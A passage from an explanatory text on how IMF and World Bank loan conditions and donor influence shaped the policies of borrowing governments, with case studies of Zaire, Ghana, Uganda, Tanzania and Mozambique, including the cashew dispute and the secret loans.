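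The limits did not hold for long. By Polak's figures, the average number of performance criteria per programme rose from fewer than six in 1968 to 1977 to more than nine and a half in 1984 to 1987. Until 1982 fewer than 5 per cent of the larger loans had eleven or more, but by the end of the decade most did. Yugoslavia had about fifteen in 1984, including one on the price of railway transport.

The IMF says it set such detailed conditions because figures for money and credit are a poor guide to the state of an economy in which the government fixes prices and rations credit. It therefore set conditions on the controls themselves. It also asked for more from governments that had failed to carry out earlier programmes. Alexandre Kafka, the director for Brazil, attributed the longer lists of conditions to the Fund's "increasing aversion to risk". Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap,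 since failed programmes give a lender some reason to be cautious. Fund staff judged that only seven of the 34 countries that had borrowed under its programmes in 1983 were relatively close to a sustainable position in their foreign payments about four years later.

The board's attitude to structural reform also changed. In 1981 the staff proposed giving more weight to free prices and a smaller state. The Mexican director, Ariel Buira, called the emphasis on price incentives "ideology and fashion" and said that his government did not expect guidance from the Fund on the role of the state. Five years later his successor, Guillermo Ortiz, accepted the emphasis on structural policies, though he did not want it to lead to many more performance criteria. In 1987 most directors agreed that the Fund should attach conditions to structural reforms that were essential to a country's foreign payments.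 When they reviewed the guidelines in 1988, they kept the wording about "exceptional" cases but agreed not to read it strictly, which allowed the Fund to exceed the limits that developing countries had won without repealing them.

Loans with few conditions also became scarcer. Since 1963 the Fund had offered them to countries whose export earnings had fallen temporarily for reasons outside their control. Polak counts 79 such loans in the four years to 1982, 28 of them to countries without a conditional programme. In the four years to 1990 there were 23, only one of them to a country without such a programme. A government hit by a fall in the price of coffee now also had to show that its policies were sound.

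### Policy framework papers and cross-conditionality

The policy framework papers were three-year plans that came with the Fund's cheapest loans from 1986. Polak saw an advantage in them because the staffs of the Fund and the Bank had to settle their disagreements over matters such as the exchange rate and how much investment the budget could afford. When officials discussed extending the papers to other countries, several large borrowers successfully resisted because they wanted to keep playing one institution off against the other. The poorest countries could not refuse the papers without giving up the cheap loans.

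A common plan also made it more likely that a dispute with one lender would become a dispute with both. Under cross-conditionality, breaking one lender's terms stops another lender's money. This can happen in the middle of a programme, whereas gatekeeping matters mainly at the start, when other lenders wait for the Fund's approval. The Fund said it wanted to work with the Bank without linking their loans in this way, but lenders and donors could make the link themselves.

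Tanzania's official donors, chiefly the Nordic countries, began to withdraw support around the beginning of 1985 and told the government to reach an agreement with the IMF or lose more aid. Basic goods disappeared from the shops, and vehicles queued for petrol. President Nyerere, who had sent the IMF's team home in 1979, let his finance minister reopen talks shortly before announcing that he would not seek another term, but he still refused to make the large concessions the IMF required. His successor's government reached an agreement in mid-1986 that covered the exchange rate, imports, state companies and crop marketing. Sweden provided the money to clear Tanzania's arrears to the IMF, which then lent it $77 million, and this opened the way to much larger sums from other creditors. The donors' condition, which appeared in no IMF agreement, had achieved what the IMF's own pressure could not.

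In the second half of the 1980s, Polak writes, commercial banks realised that they could hold up the Fund's loan by withholding their own promises of money until the debtor gave them better terms. In May 1989 the Fund allowed itself to lend in some cases before a country had settled with its banks, but it did not always do so. Michel Camdessus, by then the managing director, thought that Brazil's programme deserved support, but he refused to take it to the board until serious negotiations with the banks were under way, so the government still could not get the loan.

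### Counting the conditions

In 2014 Christine Lagarde, the Fund's managing director, said of structural adjustment: "We don't do that any more." To test this claim, Kentikelenis and colleagues searched 4,590 loan documents from 1985 to 2014 and recorded every condition. Two researchers separately sorted the conditions by policy area and settled disagreements by discussion. When in doubt, they chose the option that gave the lower count. The team counted 55,465 conditions in 131 countries.

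| Policy area | Conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt and arrears | 15,407 | 27.8% |
| Banks, money and the central bank | 13,948 | 25.1% |
| Budget and taxes | 13,756 | 24.8% |
| Trade, exchange rate and reserves | 4,885 | 8.8% |
| State companies and prices | 3,303 | 6.0% |
| Wages, jobs and pensions | 1,987 | 3.6% |
| Courts, business law and other institutions | 1,357 | 2.4% |
| Poverty reduction | 822 | 1.5% |

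The total is larger than the number of separate reforms because the researchers counted each condition as many times as it applied in a year, and lenders usually tested numerical targets every quarter. But the researchers could not obtain 58 documents that the Fund still keeps secret, many of them from its most controversial loans, such as South Korea's in 1997 to 1999. A count also gives the same weight to a limit on foreign debt and the sale of a national telephone company. More than 86 per cent of the conditions fell in the first four areas, which the researchers regard as the Fund's core business, but the others could still matter greatly to the people they affected.

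The average IMF programme had about 21 conditions in 1985 and 44 in 1999. The figure fell to 30 in 2008 and rose to 39 in 2014. Programmes had very few structural conditions in the mid-1980s, but about 16 in 1998 and 1999, when criticism of the Fund was at its height. The number of structural conditions dropped sharply in 2008, but by 2014 it had returned to its 2001 to 2007 level of about 12 per programme.

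Kentikelenis and colleagues find little evidence of fundamental change, and they accuse the Fund of an "escalating commitment to hypocrisy". Their figures do contradict Lagarde, since the Fund was still asking for structural reforms in 2014. They also argue that some of the decline in other conditions occurred because countries had already made the reforms. Countries that had borrowed for most of the thirty years had fewer state companies left to sell, and conditions on such companies became rare in their later programmes.

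The evidence that the number of conditions had returned to its old level is weaker. The researchers emphasise the median programme, which had 44 conditions in 2014, the third-highest figure in the series. But that year's average of 39 was lower than in any year from 1996 to 2007. Some of the content had also changed. The researchers found no condition in the previous decade requiring a country to free capital flows across its borders, a policy the Fund had once promoted. Minimum levels of social spending and other anti-poverty conditions appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of programmes until 1997 and in about 70 per cent from 2012. But the spending minimums were almost never binding. A government could lose its loan for overspending but usually not for spending too little on services such as clinics, and African governments missed about half of the minimums for which the researchers found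 results.

The Bank's conditions changed more clearly. Cormier and Manger's *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* analyses the wording of more than 20,000 conditions in over 1,000 Bank loans between 1989 and 2015. Software grouped words that often occurred together, and the researchers read sample documents to work out what each group was about. Conditions on freer trade and finance had largely disappeared by the early 2000s. Budget conditions became less common later in that decade, and health, education and the quality of government took up more space. Privatisation remained prominent.

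Cormier and Manger found much less variation between borrowers. The year of a loan explained up to half of the relative weight of its topics, even after allowing for differences between countries. Apart from great poverty, hardly any characteristic of a country made a substantial difference. They conclude that the Bank adapts, but for all borrowers at once. A finance minister who objected to a trade condition in 1990 might have done better to wait for the Bank to change its policy than to argue from his own country's needs. Their study covers only formal conditions, so it could have missed concessions that governments won in other discussions with the Bank.

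Neither study measures how much control governments lost. Ministers sometimes want a condition because it helps them overcome opposition at home, and some programmes break down before anyone carries out the reforms. A condition on schools can also restrict a government as much as one on tariffs. The Bank's newer conditions may well have been better for people in the borrowing countries, but the Bank still chose their subjects.

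### Lending rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2001 the IMF acknowledged that its conditions had expanded, particularly since the early 1980s, and that this had caused tension with the aim of staying out of national decisions. Under new guidelines issued in 2002, a condition must concern something reasonably within the government's control and must generally be critical to the programme or to monitoring it. Conditions should normally stay within the IMF's core areas. Under the guidelines, the IMF also expects governments to write their own letters of intent, with help from its staff.

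The IMF's later reviews found that by 2005 conditions were clearer and fewer programmes broke down permanently, but governments still needed waivers for structural criteria as often as before. In 2009 the IMF stopped using structural performance criteria, so a government that misses a reform deadline no longer automatically needs a waiver. The IMF can still turn the reform into a prior action, as it did in Romania.

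At the start of 2025, IMF staff were working from the *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024), issued in January 2024. It builds on earlier guidance and keeps lending conditional. One of its main recommendations is to make economic forecasts more realistic. This could matter to a borrower as much as a shorter list of conditions, because an overly optimistic forecast can commit a government to targets it has little chance of meeting.

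The count by Kentikelenis and colleagues ends in 2014, so it cannot show whether programmes in 2025 and 2026 have more conditions or fewer.

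## How donors came to work inside ministries and budgets

Donors also influenced policy in ways that counting conditions would miss. They paid for much of the budget, supplied the analysis, drafted strategies, trained officials and chaired the meetings that coordinated aid. A minister might approve a plan that no written condition required, because donors had prepared it and would pay for it. The most direct method was to put a foreigner in a senior post, which the Fund tried in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) in 1978.

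### Erwin Blumenthal in Zaire

Zaire stopped most of its debt payments in 1975. By early 1979 it was about $900 million behind on a foreign debt of $3 billion, according to *Erwin Blumenthal is Zaire’s last hope*, a report for bankers by Meynell, Proctor and Lascelles. President Mobutu Sese Seko had made many promises and kept few. In February 1978 he went to Brussels for talks, and his government agreed to let the IMF nominate the central bank's second-ranking official. The post went to Erwin Blumenthal, a 67-year-old West German who had run the foreign department of the Bundesbank, his country's central bank. He arrived in Kinshasa on 14 August.

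Blumenthal was responsible for monetary policy, foreign exchange and bank inspection, and could act without the governor's agreement. Within about two weeks he ordered that 30 per cent of all export receipts go to the central bank. He told banks to allocate 35 per cent of the rest to items such as raw materials and spare parts, and 33 per cent to food and medicines. In November he barred banks from doing business with about fifty companies, at least until they had repaid their overdrafts. Some belonged to politicians and some to Lito, Mobutu's uncle by marriage. By the end of the year Blumenthal had forced the currency down by about 37 per cent, according to a brief evidently written in 1979 and posted by Africa Portal (2023).

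According to one story from Kinshasa, on which Blumenthal would not comment, he refused to give Lito foreign currency for food imports. When Mobutu telephoned to overrule him, Blumenthal replied that he would obey and then take the next flight home, and Mobutu gave way. If the story is true, Blumenthal's strongest leverage was the threat to resign, because his departure would have alarmed the creditors. Mobutu's strongest leverage was Western fear of a communist takeover in a country rich in copper and cobalt, and Meynell and colleagues report that he had exploited it repeatedly.

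Blumenthal told reporters he was convinced that Zaire could be "really prosperous" in five years. He left in June 1979, after ten months, while Mobutu remained in power. Two years later the Fund authorised a three-year loan of $1.1 billion and twelve Western governments rescheduled about $600 million of debt, according to Multinational Monitor's *Zaire Debts Rescheduled* (1981). The Fund said Mobutu's stabilisation programme had made "significant progress".

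Blumenthal had more formal power than almost any later adviser, and he could stop individual payments to particular people. But he could not stay indefinitely, and any threat by the creditors to abandon Mobutu was less credible because they wanted to keep him in power.

### Projects, budgets and aid meetings

Most donor staff had no power to give orders, but they prepared the decisions that the government approved. Williams writes that by the 1990s the Bank was finding and preparing most of its projects itself. It drew up a "Country Assistance Strategy" for each borrower, which set out how much help the country would get and for what. When a project was ready, a minister signed a letter agreeing to it.

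His main example is the Local Government Development Project in Ghana, which the Bank appraised in January 1994. Ghana was handing more government work to local authorities, whose duties included road maintenance, water and some health services. Bank staff concluded that the authorities' main difficulty was a lack of revenue, and that property tax was the tax they used least well. No local authority could collect much of it without an up-to-date list of buildings and owners.

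The project therefore paid for aerial photographs, accurate town maps, street names and addresses, and then for computers to produce the tax bills. The Bank's plan specified the maps' scale, accuracy, content and contour lines. The project also trained local and central government staff in subjects such as bookkeeping, personnel management, waste management and the role of a local councillor. On-the-job training covered equipment, maintenance and safety. Williams calls this level of detail "entirely typical" of the Bank's projects.

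Bank staff had decided what was wrong with local government and which tax would fix it, and this mattered more than the map scales. Anyone who pays for an aerial survey has to specify a scale, and a town needs to know where houses are before it can tax them. Ghana could have refused the project, but a council that preferred another solution, such as a larger share of national taxes, would have needed someone else to study the idea and pay for it.

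Donors who paid for a whole service could influence it without designing every project. A report dated 1989 gives donors' share of Malawi's 1990 health budget as 85 per cent, so the figure may be a forecast. If it is roughly right, the health minister could spend about 15 per cent of the budget without a donor's agreement, plus whatever donors gave without instructions.

A poor country might have 25 or 30 official aid agencies working in it, and possibly hundreds of charities. This gave a clever minister some room to play donors off against one another, but it also overwhelmed administrations that were short of staff. The World Bank responded by chairing more coordination meetings, where donors discussed a country's policies and their own aid plans. It chaired 20 in 1986, 26 in 1992 and 30 in 1994, and other agencies chaired additional meetings.

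Two studies that Williams cites are better evidence of who prevailed in these meetings than the number of meetings is. Researchers working for the United Nations concluded in 1990 that donors had taken a growing part in coordinating aid while the role of the poorest countries' governments had shrunk. The OECD had found in 1988 that the main donors to Bangladesh used their group to influence the content and timing of the government's decisions on economic policy. Coordination probably reduced waste, but a government that could once have taken a rejected proposal to another donor now met all its donors together.

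### Governance states in Uganda and Tanzania

In Uganda and Tanzania it became hard to distinguish what donors wanted from what the finance ministry wanted. *Post-Conditionality Politics and Administrative Reform* (Harrison, 2001) calls this "post-conditionality", drawing partly on interviews with officials and others involved. Lenders no longer had to threaten these governments over basic economic policy, because the finance ministries kept inflation and deficits down themselves. Donors could instead offer money for further reforms, mostly to the administration. Harrison also calls such countries "governance states", because the reforms concerned how the state itself worked. The term "post-conditionality" can mislead, because the written conditions remained and both countries still depended heavily on aid.

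The governments of Uganda and Tanzania both disagreed with the lenders at first. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he described the Fund and the Bank as agents of outside intervention. After the economy declined further, his government adopted an adjustment programme and, on the Fund's advice, removed a finance minister who opposed the reforms. In Tanzania, donors pressed for the finance minister, Kigoma Malima, to be removed.

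Growth then returned, and in Uganda it averaged 7.4 per cent a year between 1994/5 and 1998/9. By then, many senior officials in the two finance ministries had trained in monetarist economics, which prioritises controlling the money supply and inflation. Their ministries also gained power over the rest of the government because they policed other ministries' spending. Low inflation kept aid coming in, which gave other ministers a good reason to tolerate the finance ministry.

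Donors also depended on Uganda and Tanzania, which they had presented as proof that adjustment worked. The more they invested in the two countries, the more they needed them to succeed. Harrison notes that donors criticised Uganda's ban on party competition only mildly, while they threatened to withdraw aid from neighbouring Kenya over how it was governed, and sometimes did so. Kenya had already introduced multi-party politics. Donors therefore tolerated more from a favoured government, though Harrison warns that mutual dependence can still be "severely unequal".

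Harrison reports in *The World Bank, Second Generation Reform, and Development in Africa* that Uganda's government expected donors to provide 90 per cent of the money for reforming its public service. He also quotes Ole Therkildsen, who had studied how Tanzanian ministries wrote policy. Because a policy paper helped a minister to raise money, the ministry took account of what donors were likely to prefer, and it might ask them for technical assistance to draft the paper. Many ministers and senior officials took no active part in the work beyond checking that the result would attract funds.

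Harrison calls this "conditionality at one remove", because officials disciplined themselves before any donor had objected. It is difficult to measure because a proposal that an official drops before writing it down leaves no rejected draft or letter of objection from Washington. A study of documents will therefore tend to overstate how much officials and donors agreed.

### Formal and real authority

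A government with the legal right to refuse other people's plans may keep approving them because it is threatened, or because it knows less than its advisers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over what they do.

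Their model has a boss, who makes the final decision, and a subordinate, who investigates and recommends. Here the government can play the boss and a donor's adviser the subordinate. They face at least three possible projects that look alike at first, and some of them would do serious harm, so a government that knows nothing will not pick one at random. The government learns the value of every project with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. Three things can then happen:

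- The government is informed, with probability E, and chooses the project it likes best, whatever the adviser recommends.
- The government is uninformed but the adviser is informed, with probability (1 − E)e. The adviser recommends its own favourite and the government accepts.
- Neither is informed, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and no project goes ahead.

If an overstretched ministry has E = 0.2 and a well-staffed adviser has e = 0.9, the adviser's choice prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although the ministry could legally overrule it every time. The other columns change one number at a time.

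| | E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | Better-informed ministry (E = 0.6) | Less-informed adviser (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own choice | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Adviser's choice | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| No project | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The result depends on an uninformed government accepting the advice. Accepting is sensible if the two sides' interests overlap enough that the adviser's preferred option is, on average, better for the government than doing nothing. If the government expects the recommendation to harm it, it should refuse, and the formula no longer applies.

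The government can also lose control and still be better off. Say the ministry and the adviser would prefer the same project 60 per cent of the time if both knew the facts. The ministry then gets the project it would prefer with probability 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.6), or about 0.63, compared with 0.2 without an adviser. If they would agree only 10 per cent of the time, the probability with an adviser falls to about 0.27. Much of the argument over technical assistance is about how often the two would agree, which an uninformed ministry is badly placed to judge.

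Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains real authority when the boss has too much to oversee or has to decide quickly. Both conditions would apply to a finance ministry dealing with thirty aid agencies and waiting for the next instalment of a loan. However, a better-informed boss overrules the subordinate more often, which gives the subordinate less reason to do research, so the subordinate may do less of it.

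The model fits aid imperfectly. Aghion and Tirole had organisations such as companies in mind, and where they mention a supranational body and a country, the supranational body is the boss. Treating the government as the boss instead makes sense because a sovereign government has the last word in law. But the model's adviser can influence the decision only through what it knows, whereas donors also had the money. If a ministry would lose its funds by refusing a plan, it might accept even when it knew of a better one, and the adviser's choice could then prevail up to 90% of the time. Better information alone would not have given Malawi's health ministry control of its budget.

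### Whether officials wanted the reforms

Many people in the Bank saw all this as partnership. They thought that technical help gave weak administrations skills they lacked, and that local officials had come to want the reforms for their own reasons. The political scientist E.A. Brett, whom Harrison quotes, wrote of Uganda in 1994 that its leaders probably accepted the discipline of adjustment more widely than ever before, and so depended less on outside pressure to keep to it. The conduct of the two finance ministries supports him, because they kept holding down inflation when lenders were pressing them less, which is hard to explain if they had been acting only under threat.

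This is good evidence that the officials in charge agreed with the policy, but the lenders had helped choose those officials. Uganda removed an opponent of the reforms from the finance ministry on the Fund's advice, and officials with different economic views almost certainly understood that they could lose their posts too. The reforms also made finance ministries more powerful than the ministries whose budgets they cut. When a finance minister and a donor agreed on a spending limit, the education minister might still have felt it was imposed on him.

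Harrison thinks it is no longer very useful to separate outside interests from domestic ones in these countries. That seems right for daily work in a finance ministry, where Ugandan and visiting economists might well have read the same textbooks. It is less convincing for disagreements, because a government that sincerely wants a policy may still be unable to afford to abandon it later. If the two sides had fallen out, the donors could have taken their money elsewhere, with some damage to their reputation, but Uganda would have lost nine-tenths of the funds for its own administrative reform.

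The claim that technical help built capacity also has some support. A Ghanaian council with a map, a list of properties and trained bookkeepers could do things it could not do before, and Williams accepts that such projects were meant to create a state that would eventually manage without outside help. But much of the training he describes taught officials to carry out a programme. An official could become very good at collecting property tax without learning how to judge whether the Bank had picked the right tax. In the model, such training does little to raise E.

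In *Do Donors Matter for Institutional Reform in Africa?*, Addison (2001) judged progress in improving African state institutions "patchy at best" after twenty years of debate about how to do it. He traced many of the problems to governments that had begun reforms and then become stuck partway.

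## Mozambique and its donors

Mozambique went from socialist planning to extreme dependence on Western aid in little more than a decade. Its government accepted most of what the Fund, the Bank and the donors wanted, but it refused on a few matters and hid what it was doing on others.

The ruling party, Frelimo, began as the movement that fought Portugal for independence, and it has governed since 1975. When most Portuguese settlers left, a state with very few educated people had to run hundreds of abandoned shops, farms and factories. Help came mainly from the Soviet bloc and the Nordic countries. *Donor relations and sovereignty* (Flentø and Simao, 2020) describes this as an alliance in which donors rarely pressed the government on policy, and the government could refuse the Soviet Union a naval base at Nacala. Simao, a former foreign minister of Mozambique, knows the government's dealings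 with donors firsthand but is not neutral.

### War and the first adjustment programme

Renamo, a guerrilla force built up by Rhodesia and then apartheid South Africa, fought the government until 1992. The war killed about a million people and caused more than $20 billion in damage. Drought and higher oil prices made matters worse in the early 1980s, and Soviet support later shrank. In 1984, short of money and in growing trouble with its creditors, Mozambique joined the IMF and the World Bank.

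Accounts differ on how freely Mozambique joined. Hanlon (2016), in *Following the donor-designed path to Mozambique's $2.2 billion secret debt deal*, writes that the United States would promote talks with South Africa only if Mozambique became a member. De Renzio and Hanlon (2007), in *Contested Sovereignty in Mozambique*, add that donors withheld food aid in 1983 to force the country to join, and again in 1986 to make it accept an adjustment programme. The food aid claim rests on Hanlon's earlier research, and he is a long-standing critic of the lenders. But Flentø and Simao, whose account is milder, also describe the government as already "on its knees" in 1984.

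Adjustment began in 1987, during the war. The government received loans, advisers and Paris Club debt relief in return for privatisation and lower spending. Better prices should have encouraged farmers and exporters to produce more, but many farmers were in refugee camps and Renamo was sabotaging the power lines. Meanwhile, state factories that had relied on controlled prices became unprofitable, and the Fund's budget limits soon ended open subsidies. The government made the state banks lend to the failing companies instead.

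From 1990 the Fund had more influence than the Bank, and its limits were stricter. According to Hanlon, monthly civil service pay ranged from $31 to $500 in 1991 and from $20 to $150 in 1996. Teachers and nurses fell below the poverty line, and some began to ask for informal fees. After the peace agreement of 1992, the Fund also wanted donors to cut aid by more than $100 million a year, because it thought that rebuilding the country quickly would cause inflation. The donors were willing to pay and, unusually, protested in public, and in 1995 the Fund made some concessions. A government with its own money could have decided for itself whether to risk inflation, but Mozambique's pace of reconstruction depended on an argument between the Fund and the donors.

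### Plank on the end of sovereignty

David Plank's *Aid, Debt, and the End of Sovereignty* (1993) put Mozambique's output in 1990 at about $80 a head and its aid at about $60 a head, almost double the aid figure for sub-Saharan Africa. By the World Bank's estimate, no country was poorer. Aid equalled two-thirds of measured output, though the rounded per-head figures give three-quarters.

Mozambique was as independent in law as it had been in 1975, but Plank argued that its sovereignty had in substance ended. In a passage that de Renzio and Hanlon quote, he said the government was in a weak position in negotiations because it had no other source of outside help and hardly anybody was offering other ideas about what aid was for. He objected that the lenders' orthodoxy "forecloses debate", though he did not think their policies were necessarily wrong.

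The written terms were not always severe. In July 1992 an official from one country's aid agency called the Bank a "door-mat" because its conditions on recent loans to Mozambique were so soft. Yet Plank also records that the Bank paid out nothing to Mozambique between December 1990 and August 1992. The European Community suspended an import-funding programme until the government accounted for earlier money, and Sweden cut its aid partly for a similar reason. In its plan for 1992, the government blamed slow growth in the previous two years largely on late aid, which had held back imports. A lender could therefore do considerable damage by paying late, even if its conditions were easy to meet.

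Another donor official said in 1991 that his agency dealt only with governments, but "there is no government here", so it would have to build one up. Other agencies were weakening the government by hiring away its staff. Hanlon describes heads of government departments leaving to become embassy secretaries or junior project officers because the pay was so much better. Some donors then found they had nobody left to work with and began topping up the salaries of officials who co-operated with them.

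### The cashew dispute

Cashew nuts were once Mozambique's largest export. Peasant farmers grew them, and about 10,000 people, mostly women, shelled them in factories. The factories had first claim on the crop, so farmers could not freely sell raw nuts to traders who would ship them to India. The World Bank wanted to end this protection and accepted that the factories would close. It expected farmers to gain more from free exports than the workers would lose in wages, but the government disagreed.

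In November 1995 the Bank made the change one of seven "necessary conditions" in its strategy for the country. Nearly all donors' aid depended on the Bank's approval, so missing a single condition could have cost Mozambique almost all its aid. De Renzio and Hanlon repeat, with some caution, a story about a dinner at the Bank representative's house in Maputo. A Bank manager from Washington told several ministers there that she would not send the strategy to the board without the new cashew policy, and they gave in. De Renzio and Hanlon think she would probably have backed down if the ministers had held out. But according to Flentø and Simao, the Bank blocked a $50 million loan instalment while the government was resisting, so the ministers had good reason to take the threat seriously.

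The economists McMillan, Rodrik and Welch estimated the results in a 2002 paper that de Renzio and Hanlon quote. Freer exports brought direct benefits of $6.6 million a year, or about 0.14 per cent of national output, but the cost of urban unemployment largely offset them. Farmers gained at most $5.3 million, or $5.30 a year for the average cashew-growing household. The minimum wage in 1996 was $24 a month, so a factory worker on that wage who lost her job lost as much in a year as 54 farming households gained.

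Hanlon goes further and says that traders captured any extra profit and peasants "lost out badly". The economists' estimate does not support that, since it shows a small gain for farmers. It does show that the Bank was wrong to expect farmers to gain enough to make up for the losses at the factories.

Flentø and Simao put much of the blame on the factories' new owners, who had told the government they would try to save the jobs but colluded with Indian traders and used the buildings to store raw nuts for export. If this is right, the factories might have been in trouble under any export policy, although the Bank's condition made it easier to abandon shelling. The lenders were more flexible when foreign investors wanted protection. International companies agreed to take over Mozambique's war-damaged sugar estates only if the government kept out cheap imports, and the Fund accepted this.

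The government reversed the cashew policy. From 2001 it supported new factories, gave farmers seedlings and spraying, and agreed with traders that they would export raw nuts only after the factories had bought what they needed. Hanlon reports that officials kept this quiet for five years so that donors would not have to admit it was happening. By 2006 the new factories were a public success.

### Where the government gave way and where it refused

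By 2004 aid had fallen to 23 per cent of national income, but it still equalled 48 per cent of the government's budget. A 2005 review estimated that a donor mission arrived every working day. An exact count was impossible because the Bank would not reveal how many missions it sent. Eighteen donors paid directly into the budget and discussed policy with officials in 24 working groups. In 2006 the annual review with these donors occupied many senior officials for almost two months. Ministers had to satisfy the donors without losing the support of Frelimo's factions, which Plank called a "complex and perilous balancing act".

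The main disputes ended very differently:

| Dispute | What lenders or donors wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cashew exports, 1995 | Free export of raw nuts | The government gave way, then quietly reversed the policy from 2001 |
| State banks, 1995–97 | A quick sale | The government sold both banks, and both failed |
| Land, from the early 1990s | Private ownership and mortgages | The government refused |
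| Public sector pay, 2005 | A ceiling of 7 per cent of national output | The government hired 10,000 more teachers, and the Fund later dropped the ceiling |
| Development bank, 2004–05 | No state bank for rural credit | The government did not create one, but set up district funds |
| Bank fraud and a murder, from 2001 | Prosecutions | Prosecutors announced in 2009 and 2010 that they would charge no Mozambicans |

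The lenders were most likely to get their way when they could demand one specific act and make other aid depend on it. The head of the central bank, Adriano Maleiane, wanted to clean up the accounts of the two state banks before selling them, because he did not expect to find honest buyers otherwise. The IMF and the World Bank insisted on deadlines for the sales. Bad loans and theft then cost the banking system more than $400 million, by Hanlon's figures. In November 2000, gunmen killed Carlos Cardoso, a journalist who was investigating the losses. António Siba-Siba Macuácua, a central bank official who was about to expose fraud at one of the banks, was murdered nine months later.

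Two months after the second murder, the government asked donors for $600 million and they pledged $722 million. De Renzio and Hanlon call this relationship a "pathological equilibrium", in which donors tolerated large-scale corruption as long as the country stayed stable and followed their economic policies, partly because they needed Mozambique as a success story. Donors kept asking for prosecutions, but they went on paying when there were none.

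The lenders were divided over public sector pay. The Fund's ceiling on pay prevented Mozambique from hiring enough teachers and nurses to meet international targets that the donors supported, and most donors did not back the Fund. When President Armando Guebuza authorised the extra teachers in January 2005, the Fund first said it had underestimated national output, so pay was still within the ceiling. It then raised the ceiling to 7.5 per cent and eventually removed it.

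On land, the government was the united side. The constitution makes all land state property, and peasants may stay permanently on the land they occupy. When the Bank and the United States pressed for private ownership, civil society groups held meetings across the country and parliament, unusually, joined the debate. A 1997 law kept the system and strengthened peasants' rights. In 2006 Guebuza again ruled out privatisation, although his family controlled a good deal of land and could have expected to profit from the change.

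Land is the best evidence that Mozambique could refuse a demand its donors cared about and still receive aid. But a small group held most of the government's remaining freedom. A 2004 study that de Renzio and Hanlon cite found that only the executive and the donors really took part in preparing the budget. The government sent its first poverty reduction plan, for 2001 to 2005, to donors for comment but never to parliament. Frelimo sometimes accepted a donor's terms to avoid an internal split, and it protected corrupt members for the same reason. Some of those members had profited from the donors' policies. Many of the loans under the Bank's 1988 scheme for small and medium-sized firms went to people with political connections who were buying state businesses, and the Bank admitted that borrowers would not repay 90 per cent of the scheme's loans.

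The government could achieve more by saying nothing than by disagreeing with donors openly. Donors publicly opposed Guebuza's development bank during the 2004 election campaign. His government responded with a single line in the 2006 budget that gave 144 districts about $280,000 each, or about $40 million in total. The ministries had not discussed the plan beforehand because donor representatives working inside them would have noticed. The rules for spending the money therefore came only afterwards, and some of it went on patronage. Hanlon thinks the scheme created rural jobs but would have been better if officials had been able to discuss it.

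### Capacity and authority

Flentø and Simao disagree with Plank about sovereignty, which they define as the right to rule. They argue that in more than thirty years donors never questioned Frelimo's right to govern, although they challenged the government's capacity and might redesign the tax office or tell the health ministry what to measure. The government gave up a good deal of control in return for money, and became more popular by using the money to expand schools and clinics.

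Mozambique also learned to satisfy donors on paper. Its budget support agreement with them included more than 40 indicators, most of which measured activity. One counted the children enrolled in primary school, but none measured what they learned. Flentø and Simao use a term from biology, "isomorphic mimicry", for institutions that copy the appearance of successful foreign ones without their abilities. They consider much of the reform shallow for this reason, though they think the new tax authority and budget system were solid.

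Their own history contains evidence against the claim about authority. They write that outside pressure lay behind two constitutional revisions in the late 1980s, one to allow privatisation and the other to prepare for multi-party elections. These changes affected how anyone could win the right to rule. In their view, President Joaquim Chissano gave up control of policy to preserve the state and Frelimo's leadership, and he succeeded. Frelimo's allies had bought many state companies while Renamo was still in the bush, before Mozambique's first multi-party election in 1994. The claim is most convincing if authority means only who governs.

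Donors became less tolerant after the 2009 election, in which a new opposition party could not run in seven of the eleven provinces. All 19 budget donors suspended their payments. The government was so surprised that it called several of its ambassadors home to explain. It promised reforms, and payments resumed within the year. Flentø and Simao attribute the donors' new strictness partly to piracy, drug smuggling and Guebuza's closeness to China, and point out that other African governments with similar records kept their aid. Simao, a former minister, has an interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with how calmly donors had accepted the disputed 2004 election.

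### The secret loans

Large gas discoveries in 2010 gave Mozambique's leaders hope of an income that no donor controlled. Between 2009 and 2014 the government secretly guaranteed or took on $2.228 billion of debt. Most of it went to three new state companies, in which the security service was a large shareholder:

- Ematum borrowed $850 million for a tuna fleet and maritime security.
- Proindicus borrowed $622 million to guard the coast and the offshore gas.
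- Mozambique Asset Management borrowed $535 million for ship repair.

The interior ministry took the other $221 million as credit from suppliers. Credit Suisse and the Russian bank VTB arranged the companies' loans, and the government guaranteed them without seeking the parliamentary approval the law required.

The tuna loan became public in 2013, and the Fund asked the government only to put it in the budget. When the other loans became public in 2016, the Fund stopped its payments and 14 donors suspended budget support but kept funding projects. Christine Lagarde, the Fund's head, said the government was "clearly concealing corruption".

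Hanlon argues that the lenders had prepared the way for this over several decades by rewarding officials who served foreign interests and teaching ministers that a development scheme could survive only if donors did not see it. His argument plausibly explains how the leaders may have justified the secrecy to themselves, and the cashew and district schemes support it. It explains the loans themselves much less well. The district funds were at least in a budget that parliament could read, whereas the guarantees bypassed both parliament and the donors. Hanlon also accepts that an open discussion would probably have exposed the companies' unrealistic profit forecasts and their lack of trained crews.

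Donors said they would resume budget support only after an international audit and legal action on its findings. The audit found massive fraud, but the attorney general did little about it. Mozambique's prosecutors began to act in earnest only after South Africa and Britain had arrested a former finance minister and several foreign bankers at the request of American courts. Flentø and Simao conclude that the loss of aid did not change the leadership's attitude, and that by 2020 Frelimo was probably stronger than in 2016. Others lost more from the cut in aid than the people who had arranged the loans. Donors had meanwhile moved their money to charities and UN agencies, which hired many of the government's best officials.

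### Debt and the Fund in 2025 and 2026

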